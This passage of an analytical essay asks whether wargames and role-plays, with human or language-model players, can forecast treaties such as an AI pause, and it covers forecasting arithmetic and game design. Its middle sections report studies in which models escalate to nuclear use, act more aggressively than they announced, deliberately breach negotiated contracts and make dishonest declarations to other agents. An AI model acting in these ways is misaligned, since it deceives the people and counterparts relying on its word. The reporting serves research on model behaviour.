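If students and officials made the same choices, researchers could run hundreds of cheap games with students and learn something about governments. Armstrong found the evidence fairly encouraging. Robert Mandel concluded in a 1977 review of political role-playing that experts and novices produced similar results. In his steel case, Green gave eight groups a chairman who had volunteered as a "natural leader" and put volunteers with quantitative skills in the technical roles. Five of these groups were right, as were five of the nine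 groups whose roles were assigned at random. But the volunteers came from a mathematics class and the case concerned a steel plant, so the result may not apply to heads of government making decisions about nuclear weapons.

Research on nuclear crises gives more reason for caution. In a 2018 study of Cold War wargame records, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that the American officials and strategists who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In surveys by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, however, most ordinary Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save American soldiers' lives.

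The officials argued with colleagues for hours and faced an opponent, while the survey respondents answered alone in a few minutes. The two groups also considered different crises, decades apart. The officials' greater restraint could therefore reflect either the method or a real difference between elites and the public. For this reason, Erik Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider, who argued in 2022 that scholars of international relations should use wargames more, treat the choice of players as part of the research design.

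The SIGNAL project at Berkeley and two American nuclear laboratories built an online game in which three players run rival countries, some with nuclear weapons. Because anyone can play, researchers can collect many games and change one feature at a time, such as the types of weapon available. Unlike survey respondents who approve a nuclear strike, players who launch one have to deal with the retaliation, though only within the game.

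Schneider's International Crisis Wargame instead put its 580 players, many with experience in government, the armed forces or industry, into teams. Each team acted as a cabinet in a crisis between two nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack and whether the team could launch one against the other side's system. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but teams that could launch a cyberattack tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces.

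Experiments like this are better at measuring the effect of a change to the game than at predicting what a president will do. Schneider's players may have been more or less cautious than real leaders. If that bias was about the same in every version of the game, the difference between versions could still be informative. AI researchers could use the same approach to test whether reliable inspections make a pause more common.

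Researchers would still need to check whether officials respond to inspections as students do. Most of the 43 published games of Intelligence Rising had students or AI specialists as players. If former arms-control negotiators played the same scenario and also made few agreements, the choice of players would be a less likely explanation for how rare agreements were in the published games. If the negotiators agreed far more often, those games would be a poor guide to how officials would act.

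### Climate deals in an afternoon

World Climate players negotiate over the same problem as real governments, so their results can be compared directly. The players often seem to reach the target. In the four climate role-plays that MIT's outlets described, three groups cut projected warming to about 2 °C or less, and the fourth was at 3.6 °C after its first round. Governments have not managed this. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world was heading for 2.3 to 2.5 °C of warming this century if countries kept their pledges, and 2.8 °C under the policies then in place.

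However, three out of four is not a reliable success rate, because the university that helped create the exercise published these accounts, and successful sessions are more likely to be written up than failed ones. The main evaluation of World Climate, by Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues in 2018, covered about 2,000 players but mainly measured what they learned and whether they felt more motivated to act. A proper count would include every session, the number of rounds it needed and the warming at the end of each round.

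The Paris session of 2015 also shows that an exercise's measured accuracy depends on what a researcher scores. The players predicted governments' pledges well in the first round but badly in the second and final round, when they promised far larger cuts. The final round would still count as a success if scored against the goal that governments adopted in Paris, which was to keep warming well below 2 °C.

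An AI game can go wrong in the same way. Players may correctly predict that the US and China will declare that humans must stay in control of AI, but wrongly predict that either will close a data centre to ensure this. The players also took three hours, while governments took 23 years to get from the 1992 UN climate convention to the Paris Agreement.

### Should anyone use a game to predict?

Many practitioners share Bloomfield's doubts about using games to predict. Their best argument is that a game's result depends on choices unrelated to the real rivals, such as who plays, when the story starts and how the facilitator rules. The AI Futures Project's players, for instance, got a pause with one alarmed government and none with another. Curry's evidence of errors in old games adds to these doubts, because professionals ran those games and presumably thought them realistic.

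Armstrong and Green answer that leaders have to predict their rivals anyway. A president deciding whether to offer China a deal is already guessing how Beijing will respond. The alternative to an imperfect game is usually the judgement of advisers, and in Green's experiments that kind of judgement was hardly better than chance. By this standard, a method only needs to be right more often than whatever people would otherwise rely on.

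A role-play can also be useful when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong used role-plays to forecast a negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. People who only read about the dispute put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, while the role-players cancelled it 42 per cent of the time. Agreement was the more likely result by both methods, but the real parties cancelled. Anyone who had seen the role-plays would have had a stronger reason to prepare for that.

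For narrow questions, Armstrong and Green have the better case. If American and Chinese officials were about to meet with three known proposals on the table, their governments could well learn something from ten separate role-plays of the meeting that a panel of experts would miss. The practitioners' objection is much stronger against the AI games people cite, in which a few players work through an invented decade or crisis and agree on a treaty. Green's 62 per cent accuracy figure does not apply to those games, and nobody has yet measured how accurate they are.

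## Do games played by language models give better evidence?

Human players are slow and expensive, which is one reason nobody knows how accurate AI games are. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and strategy, language models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), AI agents completed about 120,000 negotiations in a competition to write the best instructions for them.

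With that many games, organisers can change one condition and keep the rest the same. They could run a crisis between the United States and China 200 times with reliable inspections and 200 times without, and no player would be tired, friendly with the other team or experienced from an earlier session. This makes language models better than people for finding out which parts of a game determine how it ends. Their games are weaker evidence of what governments would do, because a small change in the models' instructions may reverse the ending, and there is little evidence that they bargain as officials do.

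### How a model plays a government

The organisers write a prompt, the text that describes the country a model leads, the country's goals and the events so far. The model replies with a move. A program or a second model works out the consequences, which the organisers add to the prompt for the next turn.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set up eight fictional nations with colours for names and histories loosely based on those of real countries. One model played all eight. The game had 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation first wrote a short private note about its situation, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to a nuclear strike. It could also send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 acted as facilitator and described the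 results of the moves. In the prompts, the researchers wrote that the moves would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

A treaty game would need the same parts, with moves for offering terms, signing, inspecting and cheating. The organisers would still have to decide how often inspectors catch cheating, so replacing the human facilitator with a model does not remove the facilitator's influence.

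### Early results on older models

Rivera and colleagues ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no attack. They gave every action a score, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and tracked the average. All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario without an attack, and none showed a significant fall in its score by the end. Every model also built up its armed forces, although disarmament was an available action.

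The scoring makes these games look more hostile than most of their moves were. A non-violent escalation adds 12 points, as much as six conciliatory actions subtract. In the scenario without an attack, violent and non-violent escalation together made up about 13 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and a smaller share for GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time.

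Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The prompts gave some nations the aim of changing the world order and others the aim of preserving it, and the researchers say they did not adequately test how the models behave without conflicting goals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) built on their design but changed the nations, the scenarios, the list of actions and the models, so if its nations had behaved differently, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

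### Experts and models in the same crisis

None of those results were compared with human play. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to people and to models. The 214 human players, most of them from universities, government, the armed forces or intelligence, formed 48 teams that advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese boats near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. To simulate a team, a single model wrote out a conversation between six imaginary players and then chose the team's actions.

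For each model, the table shows how many of the 21 possible actions had no statistically detectable difference between how often the model chose them and how often the human teams did. It also shows how often teams that tried to calm the crisis in the first move became aggressive in the second.

| Players | Actions that matched the human teams | Aggressive second move after a calming first one |
|---|---|---|
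| Human experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, but GPT-4 was closest to them in how its second move depended on its first. Which model is most human therefore depends on which behaviour matters. GPT-4o, the newest of the three, matched people on the fewest actions, so newer models do not necessarily play more like people.

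Language models may be more useful for measuring the effect of changing one condition. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressively China responded. Only China's response affected what the human teams did, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But two of these three results were the absence of an effect, and a model whose choices depended little on the briefing would have matched those too.

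The players' attitudes ought to matter, but the models' choices did not differ detectably between a team described as all strict pacifists and one described as all "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". An organiser who used these models to simulate a Senate of hawks and doves would probably learn very little about ratification.

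Instructions could also backfire. The human teams had orders from the president to protect American lives first, then the fleet, and to avoid a wider crisis. When the researchers added these orders to GPT-3.5's prompt, it fired at the Chinese vessels more often. The order to protect lives may have made it more likely to shoot first.

All three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to hold better discussions. Their game also had no Chinese team, so it could not have ended in an agreement.

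### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played as leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced their intended move. They then chose their real moves at the same time, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

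At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The most accommodating move a model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

Human players in the Cold War games that Pauly studied were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than language models are. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models also led to more nuclear use, so the difference may be partly due to replacing humans with machines.

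But Payne's rules also reward escalation. The side that makes the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points ends the game. If one side offers a small concession while the other mobilises its army, the side that made the offer loses territory and gets nothing in return. Payne says each side's gain is the other's loss, and he lists no settlement that would count as a success for both. He is puzzled that the models refused to concede and suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, though a simpler explanation is that conceding was a bad move in this game.

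The rules alone cannot explain how the models played, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats, making it the only game without a nuclear strike. Payne makes a similar argument against the objection that his Cold War descriptions steered the models. He replies that the same descriptions produced cautious play from one model and aggressive play from another.

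GPT-5.2 was cautious only in games without a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of those games and won six of the eight with a deadline, mostly by escalating much further. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. In Mosterd and Rutte's experiment, time pressure made people who bargained for themselves more likely to settle, but GPT-5.2 had no option to settle, so a deadline only brought defeat closer.

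The players' announcements in these games are also relevant to treaties. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once its moves approached or crossed the nuclear threshold, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. A rival government that trusted Claude because it had kept its small promises would have made a serious mistake.

### When one instruction changes the ending

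An article in War on the Rocks describes a game in which AI players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, over a disputed border. The organisers expected the same escalation. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

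The writers suggest that the goals of the game, not the models' character, cause the escalation. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. But the writers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players started without set goals and could write any move they liked, and the writers do not know which difference mattered.

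| | Players choose their own aims | The game sets a goal of prevailing |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | A way out of the crisis (War on the Rocks) | Nuclear war (War on the Rocks) |
| Players choose from a list | Neither study tried this | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

Testing the missing combination, a list of moves with no set goal, would help most. If models given that combination also found a way out of the crisis, the goal would be the more likely cause of nuclear use. If they used nuclear weapons, the list might be the cause, perhaps because it offers them dozens of military options every turn. Researchers would have to run all four combinations with the same models and crisis, since the two studies also differed in their stories and scoring.

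An AI treaty game could have the same problem. Suppose that 1,000 runs of a US-China game produce 700 treaties, with a margin of error from chance of about three percentage points. The organisers then add one sentence to the American prompt, telling the president never to let China take the lead in AI, and the next 1,000 runs produce 100 treaties. Both figures are precise, but neither is the probability of a real treaty. To choose between them, a forecaster would need to know what a real president wants, and could not learn that from the model.

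Repeated games with one model share whatever biases that model has, so they count for much less than the same number of independent cases. War on the Rocks compares this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very consistent wrong answer. Using models from several companies would help reveal biases that the models do not share, but they may all have learned from much the same books and articles about great-power rivalry.

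The list of moves could distort a treaty game in either direction. If "sign a verified pause" is on the list, a model can choose it without working out what to limit or who inspects. If the model has to write the terms itself, the talks may fail over details, as real talks do. Including the pause on the list therefore makes for an easier test of whether a quick deal is possible, and would probably produce more treaties.

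### Do models reach agreements and keep them?

Researchers seem to have done little work on language models that negotiate treaties on arms, climate or AI. The closest evidence on agreement and compliance comes from simpler bargaining games and business contracts.

In the games in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several agents have to reach a joint deal while one of them works against the others. Two models that reason at length before answering agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. Models without this kind of reasoning often accepted deals worth less to them than their own stated minimum, which inflated their agreement rates.

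In the earlier bargaining example, China gained only from a deal that gave it 8 points or more. A model playing China might accept 5 because it tends to be agreeable, and the game would then end in a treaty that no Chinese government would sign. A treaty researcher could easily miss this error. Organisers can correct for it by giving each side a private minimum and excluding any deal below it, but they would have to guess a real government's minimum.

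Models do not always keep the agreements they make. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models bought goods under contracts they had negotiated. When GPT-5.6 Sol bought from a cooperative supplier, it complied on 83 per cent of turns but broke the contract without provocation in 90 per cent of games. It typically waited until all the goods had arrived and then withheld the last payment. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of buyers' breaches as deliberate.

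The two figures show how misleading a compliance rate can be. A country that honours a pause for nine years and secretly builds superintelligence in the tenth has complied 90 per cent of the time. For an AI treaty, whether anyone ever commits a serious breach matters much more than the compliance rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's timing fits the theory of repeated games, so breaches might be rarer in a contract with no known end.

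Models also mislead each other about their plans. In a game about sharing natural resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do next with what they did. Even without permission to lie, 44 per cent of their declarations were dishonest. Permission raised the figure to 65 per cent, so a single instruction again made a large difference. Most of the dishonesty was bluffing or misdirection. Betrayals of a peaceful promise made up at most 2 per cent of declarations, so a high rate of lying need not mean that a treaty would collapse.

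Other games give similar evidence, but they don't establish how often real partners would cheat. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises in single-round games when they gain by it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) sorted the promises that models made while playing France in the board game Diplomacy by type, and checked them against later moves. Models broke promises to support another player or join an attack more often than other kinds, such as promises not to attack. This pattern would be more encouraging for a treaty that requires restraint than for one that requires active help, but each model played only eight games.

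*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing the conditions for a treaty. Its players choose each turn between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. It tests how a third player, a known final turn and public messages each affect the chance of war. Early war remained common even with these changes. The players could talk, but they had no inspectors and could not sign anything, so a game with verification might end differently.

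*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) models an international agreement, though its players are not language models. They are programs that learn by trial and error, and they represent countries that choose climate policies each year from 2016 to 2085. The model separates forming an agreement from carrying it out. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether stronger penalties in an AI treaty would make members more likely to comply but discourage countries from joining. The countries in the model are idealised, so such a test would not predict what any real government would do.

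### Testing the models against real negotiations

Researchers can check a simulated negotiation against a real one. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) did this for talks between political parties over forming a government. Accuracy varied with the model and the country. In any test on past events, the model's training data may include the result, so a correct "prediction" of which coalition formed may simply repeat that data.

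A fairer test would use talks that have not happened yet. Before a scheduled meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, researchers could write down the two sides' known positions, run several models under several different prompts, and publish the results. They would soon learn whether any set-up did better than guessing. They could also give the same materials to human role-players, whose record in Green's experiments provides a benchmark. Testing predictions for a few dozen such meetings would provide better evidence about accuracy than running another 100,000 games that can't be compared with a real outcome.

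Games between models may also become more direct evidence about governments. War on the Rocks expects future leaders to decide together with AI systems, so it wants to study machines' strategic decisions for their own sake. If an American president asked a model whether to accept a Chinese offer, that model's habits would affect the chance of a treaty. Researchers would then want to test the same model with the instructions the White House actually uses, including any deadline, because GPT-5.2 was restrained in one kind of game and launched nuclear strikes in another.

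## How much should a game result change a forecast, and what would make it count for more?

Organisers can measure how often players reach agreement by running a game enough times, with people or with language models. A forecaster also needs to know how often the players would agree if no real treaty were coming, which is much harder to measure. If they would agree equally often whether or not a real treaty were coming, their agreement should not change the forecast.

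### Updating on an agreement

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence, combines the two figures. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 5 per cent chance of a rapid treaty on AI. A game ends in agreement 70 per cent of the time if such a treaty is coming and 50 per cent of the time if it is not.

The players cannot see the future, so these two rates differ only if something that would help real governments agree also affects the players. For instance, officials who had recently become frightened of AI might both push for a treaty at work and play more cooperatively in a game.

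An agreement in the game is 1.4 times as probable if a treaty is coming as if one is not (0.7 / 0.5), so its likelihood ratio is 1.4. The forecaster's starting probability of 5 per cent is equivalent to odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 1.4 gives 0.074, which is a probability of just under 7 per cent (0.074 / 1.074).

With several independent games, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1.4 for each agreement and by 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5) for each failure. Seven agreements and three failures multiply the odds by about 2.3 (1.4⁷ × 0.6³).

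| Rates of agreement with and without a treaty coming | Result | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | One agreement | 1.4 | 7% |
| 70% and 50% | One failure | 0.6 | 3% |
| 70% and 50% | Seven agreements in ten games | 2.3 | 11% |
| 70% and 50% | Six agreements in ten games | 1.0 | 5% |
| 60% and 10% | One agreement | 6 | 24% |
| 60% and 10% | One failure | 0.4 | 2% |

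The forecaster would expect seven agreements in ten games if a treaty were coming and five if not. Six is midway between the two, so it leaves the forecast about where it was. News that most games ended in agreement may therefore be no evidence for a treaty.

A single agreement in the game with rates of 60 and 10 per cent moves the forecast more than seven agreements across ten of the easier games. Players in the harder game agree less often even when a treaty is coming, but their agreement is stronger evidence because they rarely agree when real governments would not.

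Nobody knows these rates for any AI game, so a forecaster should allow for that uncertainty. Suppose there is an even chance that the easier game is useless because it ends in agreement 60 per cent of the time whatever governments do. The averaged rates are then 65 and 55 per cent, and one agreement raises the forecast to just under 6 per cent instead of 7.

The rates also have to suit the game. Players of Intelligence Rising made few agreements in 43 games. If "few" meant four, a forecaster who applied the rates of 70 and 50 per cent would put the chance of a treaty below one in a billion. It makes more sense to assume that the game's scoring makes agreements rare either way, with rates of perhaps 12 and 8 per cent. Four agreements in 43 games would then lower the forecast only from 5 per cent to about 4.5, even if every game were independent.

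### Games that share their organisers

Games are independent if the result of one would not help anyone predict the result of another. Ten games run by the same group are rarely independent. A facilitator who tends to approve vague deals will approve them in all ten. A briefing that frightens one set of players will probably frighten the others, and players from the same circles arrive with similar beliefs about China and AI.

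Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from each household, and their formula works for games too. If n is the number of games and r is the correlation between any two of them, the games carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the games are unrelated and 1 if they must all end the same way. If half of all games end in agreement, a correlation of 0.3 means that one agreement raises the chance of agreement in another game from 50 to 65 per cent.

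With a correlation of 0.3 between games, 43 games give about as much information as three independent ones (43 / 13.6). Running more of them adds little, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3. The ten games in the example would be equivalent to 2.7, and as a rough adjustment, seven agreements would then raise the forecast to about 6 per cent instead of 11. Varying the games helps more than repeating them, since twenty games by organisers so different that the correlation was only 0.05 would be equivalent to about ten independent games.

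The value of 0.3 is invented, but the Intelligence Rising games do have a lot in common. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Avin helped run 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. Twenty-one took place in Britain, and groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. The facilitators also find new ones through their professional networks, so the newcomers may add less variety than you'd expect from their number.

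Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a similar problem in military games in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). One organisation gave a finding more weight each time it turned up in another game. The findings were mostly comments from senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same experts repeatedly. An expert with a favourite theory could supply the same finding at every game, which gave it what Rubel calls "artificial weight".

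Two games can also produce the same event for different reasons. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. In the first, the umpires were testing the ships' defences. In the second, they sank the ships on purpose to see how players would report the losses, so that game is not evidence that the ships were vulnerable. An AI facilitator might likewise let a weak treaty through in the third turn because the fourth is supposed to be about inspections.

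### When an organiser's beliefs come back as a finding

In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine the result of each move. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the results, and they sometimes choose the situation they need for the next turn, then decide what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks freely assessed games are useful for finding faults in a plan, but he thinks nobody should use them to predict who would win. Diplomacy in AI exercises is almost always freely assessed. Intelligence Rising, for example, has a fixed technology tree, but a facilitator judges whether a treaty takes effect.

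A facilitator's judgement about which proposals to approve can change the results even when players do the same things. Suppose players propose a pause in 80 per cent of games. A facilitator who thinks pauses are practical approves 90 per cent of the proposals, and a sceptical colleague approves 40 per cent. The first will report agreement in 72 per cent of games and the second in 32 per cent. Each may take the result as confirmation of what they already believed.

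In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, which Rubel watched, players had to make fast decisions on the brink of war with the help of a new computer network. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive moves so the players could strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised the speed of command that the network had made possible. Rubel thinks the leadership's unrealistic behaviour made that conclusion invalid.

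A finding from Intelligence Rising raises the same doubt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early, and they report that companies did outpace governments in most games. The players could have prevented this, so their failure is some evidence about how hard it is to regulate in time. But it would be stronger evidence if the designers had not built this pattern into the game.

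In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual ways of judging moves become unreliable when a game is about a new problem with little experience or data to go on. This happens, he says, because people wrongly believe that adjudicators are impartial and because designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output. Organisers could respond by recording the adjudicators' rulings, and the reasons for them, as carefully as the players' moves, so that readers can see how many agreements depended on a generous ruling.

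Organisers may also have reasons to prefer one result. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of experienced wargamers, lists three conditions present in nearly all known cases of scientific fraud. The researchers thought they knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. The working group thinks all three are clearly present in wargaming, though this does not prove anyone has cheated. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) warns that the senior people who commission games may have lost their expertise because they have spent years managing organisations instead of running games, so they may not notice that a game has only confirmed what they hoped.

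Playing a game can also change a forecaster's mind by more than the evidence justifies. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that a gripping game affects people more like real experience than like a book or film, "for good or ill". Yet even a novel can have a strong effect, as their example shows. Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about biological terrorism, reportedly affected President Clinton more than everything he had learned from officials. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. After a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

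The money may have been well spent, but a thriller is not evidence of how likely an attack is. A player who has just negotiated a pause can check for the same effect with some arithmetic. Raising a forecast of a rapid treaty from 5 to 30 per cent in an afternoon implies that the agreement in the game was about eight times as probable if a treaty is coming as if one is not. Few people would defend that ratio if asked about it directly.

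### What games can support without a forecast

Rubel calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and likely causes and effects, but people must still judge how far it applies. Much of this knowledge does not depend on how often anything happens.

One game is enough to show that a path to a treaty is conceivable. If the players reach a deal while pursuing their countries' interests, there is at least one series of offers that people in those roles might accept. Perla and McGrady distinguish between the story designers give the players and the story players create through their decisions. This matters because a path is only as convincing as the steps players took themselves. If the facilitator announced that inspectors could detect every secret training run, the players have found a path for a world with perfect inspections.

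Rubel suggests a way to explore such paths more systematically. The designers write down what the enemy's leaders believe and who among them has influence, and the umpires judge every move strictly on that basis. The designers can then repeat the game with different beliefs. The AI Futures Project's games with an alarmed government come close to this method, though the organisers have not published a series in which they changed only the leaders' beliefs.

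A game can also reveal that a plan is missing. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless the state formally requested it. The law set that requirement, so it applied whether or not the disaster in the game was realistic. Girven reports that players in RAND's six sessions of Two Moonshots repeatedly saw a need for credible technical verification, faster analysis of AI threats and a better way for the government to work with leading AI companies. Officials can check for themselves whether anyone in government can verify a company's claim to have AGI.

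Planners may not fix a weakness that a game reveals. Perla and McGrady point out that a FEMA game in July 2004 did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Planners may also ignore an inconvenient warning. At a Japanese naval wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, someone asked what would happen if American aircraft carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question because a serious answer would have undermined a plan that relied on surprise. They could at least have searched the area more thoroughly, which would have made sense even if they had thought an ambush unlikely. Similarly, if an agreement collapses in a game, a treaty planner can take precautions against that outcome even while thinking it unlikely.

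Games are perhaps most reliable for testing the wording of a treaty. Rubel notes that in a wargame about command and control, the players really do send and misunderstand orders, even though the battle is imaginary. He therefore thinks researchers can treat those communications much like experimental data. Similarly, teams in a treaty game really do interpret the clauses they are given. If one team finds a way to keep training a banned model without breaking the text, real lawyers might find it too, even if the players were students and not Chinese officials.

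The same applies when players misread each other. After a deal, the organisers could ask each team to write down privately what the deal requires it to stop doing, then compare the answers. If the answers differ, the wording is ambiguous, though the game would not show how Chinese officials would read it. Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, describe wargames as immersive thought experiments in which players rely on their own knowledge and ways of thinking, so a team that does not know how Beijing drafts treaties cannot learn it by playing.

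For all these purposes, the lack of independence between games matters much less. Rubel recommends ignoring how many times something happens and combining what each game reveals about a different part of the problem. If one game exposes a loophole for rented chips and another exposes a dispute over who pays the inspectors, the drafters have learned about two problems, even if the same facilitator ran both games.

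Scholars disagree about whether wargames should meet the standards of experiments. Contributors to War on the Rocks argue for more experimental methods. They found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control groups and did not adequately measure how much of a result was due to chance. David Banks of King's College London thinks such standards leave out much of what wargames do well. In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, he proposes judging some games by other standards, such as how well they explain a single outcome or reveal how several causes combine. He calls models that can predict "very rare".

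They are partly addressing different questions. An account of how the Singapore Agreement collapsed can teach a great deal about how companies undermine a treaty, even without a control group. But someone who says a game's result shows that a real treaty is more likely is making a claim about probability, and the experimental standards are right for that claim. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, note that games let scholars study rare events. Because these events are rare, though, there are few real cases to check the games against.

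Researchers can also use the two approaches one after the other. *Wargaming research*, which summarizes academic work on the subject, describes a project on cyber conflict that began with two wargames, Island Intercept and Netwar. The researchers used the games to identify three kinds of strategy that governments and other groups might adopt, then tested people's preferences in a large survey experiment. A treaty project could use a few games to find out what players object to, then ask several hundred officials which of those objections would make them oppose a treaty.

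### A better test of a rapid treaty

A game meant to inform a forecast should make agreement hard for the same reasons it is hard for governments. Ten changes would help, and organisers have tried most of them, though rarely together.

| Change | Weakness it repairs | Main cost | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team that must ratify | Players answer to nobody | More players, with little to do until there is a text | Bloomfield's teaching games; one climate session with a second round |
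| Written instructions for negotiators | Players offer things a government would refuse | Whoever writes the instructions may decide the result | Presidential orders in the Taiwan experiment by Lamparth and colleagues |
| Breaks of several days | No time to consult or reconsider | Players drop out, and officials cannot spare the time | No known AI exercise; the MIT game of 1958 did last three days |
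| Secret choices about compliance | A signature counts as success | Extra turns and record-keeping | Intelligence Rising's defection check |
| Players who know China well | Western players guess what Beijing wants | Few people qualify | An earlier Taiwan game in which a researcher played a Chinese official |
| Randomly assigned conditions | Nobody knows what caused the result | Dozens or hundreds of games | Experimental wargames on nuclear crises come closest |
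| Outside adjudicators | The organisers' beliefs affect the endings | Fees and training | White cells in large wargames |
| Predictions recorded before play | Hindsight | Very little | No known AI exercise publishes them |
| Publication of every ending | People retell only the striking games | Clients may object | Payne's 21 games between language models |
| Trials on disguised past negotiations | Nobody knows how often players agree when governments fail to | Months of historical research | The student replay of Lausanne, without the disguise |

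The ratifying team should see only the text and its voters' interests, not the friendly conversation that produced the deal. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise organisers to put a game's sponsor on the opposing side, and never to let the sponsor adjudicate or play the home side. A group that campaigns for an AI treaty could follow this advice by having its members play the senators who want to reject the treaty. The members would then have to look for real faults in the text, and would be less able to steer the game toward the result they prefer.

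Instructions are harder to get right, because a single sentence in them may change the result for human players, as it can for language models. Organisers could write a strict and a flexible version and assign them at random. Suppose the teams agree in 80 per cent of games with flexible instructions and 10 per cent with strict ones. If specialists on both governments put the chance that real negotiators would get flexible instructions at one in five, the combined rate is 24 per cent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10). Readers who disagreed could substitute their own figure.

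Breaks between sessions would help organisers estimate how long a treaty would take to negotiate, which they cannot do from a short game. Four half-day sessions over two weeks would give negotiators time to send drafts to colleagues playing their ministries at home and wait for written replies. The organisers could count how many times a text had to go back to the ministries before both sides accepted it. If it took eight exchanges, and former diplomats said a real exchange takes about three weeks, those consultations alone would take nearly six months. That estimate is rough, but it has a clearer basis than the hours players spent in the room.

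Sessions should not push players into a decision. War on the Rocks points out that games, unlike reality, give players a strong bias towards action. Rubel adds that players are too aggressive partly because there is no "tomorrow" after the last move. Organisers could let teams adjourn without a deal and choose the final turn at random, so that nobody could safely save a betrayal for the end.

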